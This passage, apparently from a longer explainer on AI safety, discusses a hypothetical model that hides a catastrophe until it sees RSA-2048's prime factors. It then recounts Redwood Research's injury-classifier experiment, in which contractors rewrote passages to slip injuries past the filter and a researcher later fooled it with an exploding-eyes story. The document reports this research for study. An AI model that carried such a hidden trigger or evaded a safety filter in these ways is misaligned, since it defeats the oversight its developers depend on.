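For some triggers, even a perfect estimate would be too small to train on. Matolcsi's counterexample, which goes back to Paul Christiano, is a model that waits to see the prime factors of RSA-2048 before causing a catastrophe. Each factor is about 1,024 binary digits long, so a random number of that length has roughly one chance in 10³⁰⁸ of being one of them. Matolcsi expects a signal that small to be indistinguishable from noise, so training would leave the model's plan unchanged.

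Hilton suggested that testers might get round such problems by defining a distribution that nobody can sample from. His example was the set of inputs whose hash is a long string of zeros. For RSA-2048, testers could specify inputs that contain two primes whose product is the published number. An estimator that reasoned about the model's structure might use that description without knowing the primes. But the testers would have to suspect this particular trigger among countless others.

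### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried both filtering and adversarial training on a deliberately simple kind of catastrophe in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). A language model continued short story excerpts by one sentence, and any new injury to a character counted as a catastrophe. Human labellers could recognise injuries, but the researchers assumed that people could check only tens of thousands of outputs in training, while the model would produce hundreds of millions in deployment. They therefore trained a classifier on the human labels and used it to filter the model's outputs. Developers can sometimes use a slow detector to train a fast one in this way, which is another answer to ARC's assumption about cost.

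The researchers used adversarial training only on the classifier and did not change the story-writing model. Contractors rewrote passages until the classifier accepted one that still contained an injury, and the researchers added these passages to the classifier's training data. In one round, contractors used a tool that suggested which words to replace. After all the training, the average time contractors needed to fool the classifier rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

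The researchers also tested the classifier on about 100,000 ordinary passages, 2,447 of which contained injuries. It missed two of these both before and after the adversarial training, a miss rate of about 0.08%. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages, but this mattered little because the story-writing model could try again. Human judges found the filtered stories almost as good as the unfiltered ones.

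Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack but did not measurably improve it on ordinary text. The classifier missed so few cases that the test could hardly have detected an improvement. Ziegler and colleagues said that measuring such high reliability by random sampling is very expensive, and suggested trying the splitting technique that Parulekar and Liu later adapted for language models.

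Redwood originally planned to also use the classifier to train the story-writing model, but decided that a filter would be enough. Its reasoning, which was close to the objection, was that ordinary training could make the model 99.9% reliable, and that developers could build the classifier into the model and filter its outputs for perhaps 0.1% more compute. Redwood later added that the question was subtler than it had thought and that it no longer completely stood by this argument.

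Redwood also conceded that its first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, a researcher took about 40 minutes to produce a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass the filter. Redwood suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style of attack.

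In hindsight, Redwood would have trained the story-writing model itself and chosen a catastrophe that takes skill to cause. Its classifier could let an injury through because it had misunderstood the story, and more training against attacks can't fully fix that. A model should learn to avoid harm more easily if it can cause harm only through skilled, deliberate action. Redwood's team moved on to simpler tasks in which a program could check for failures.
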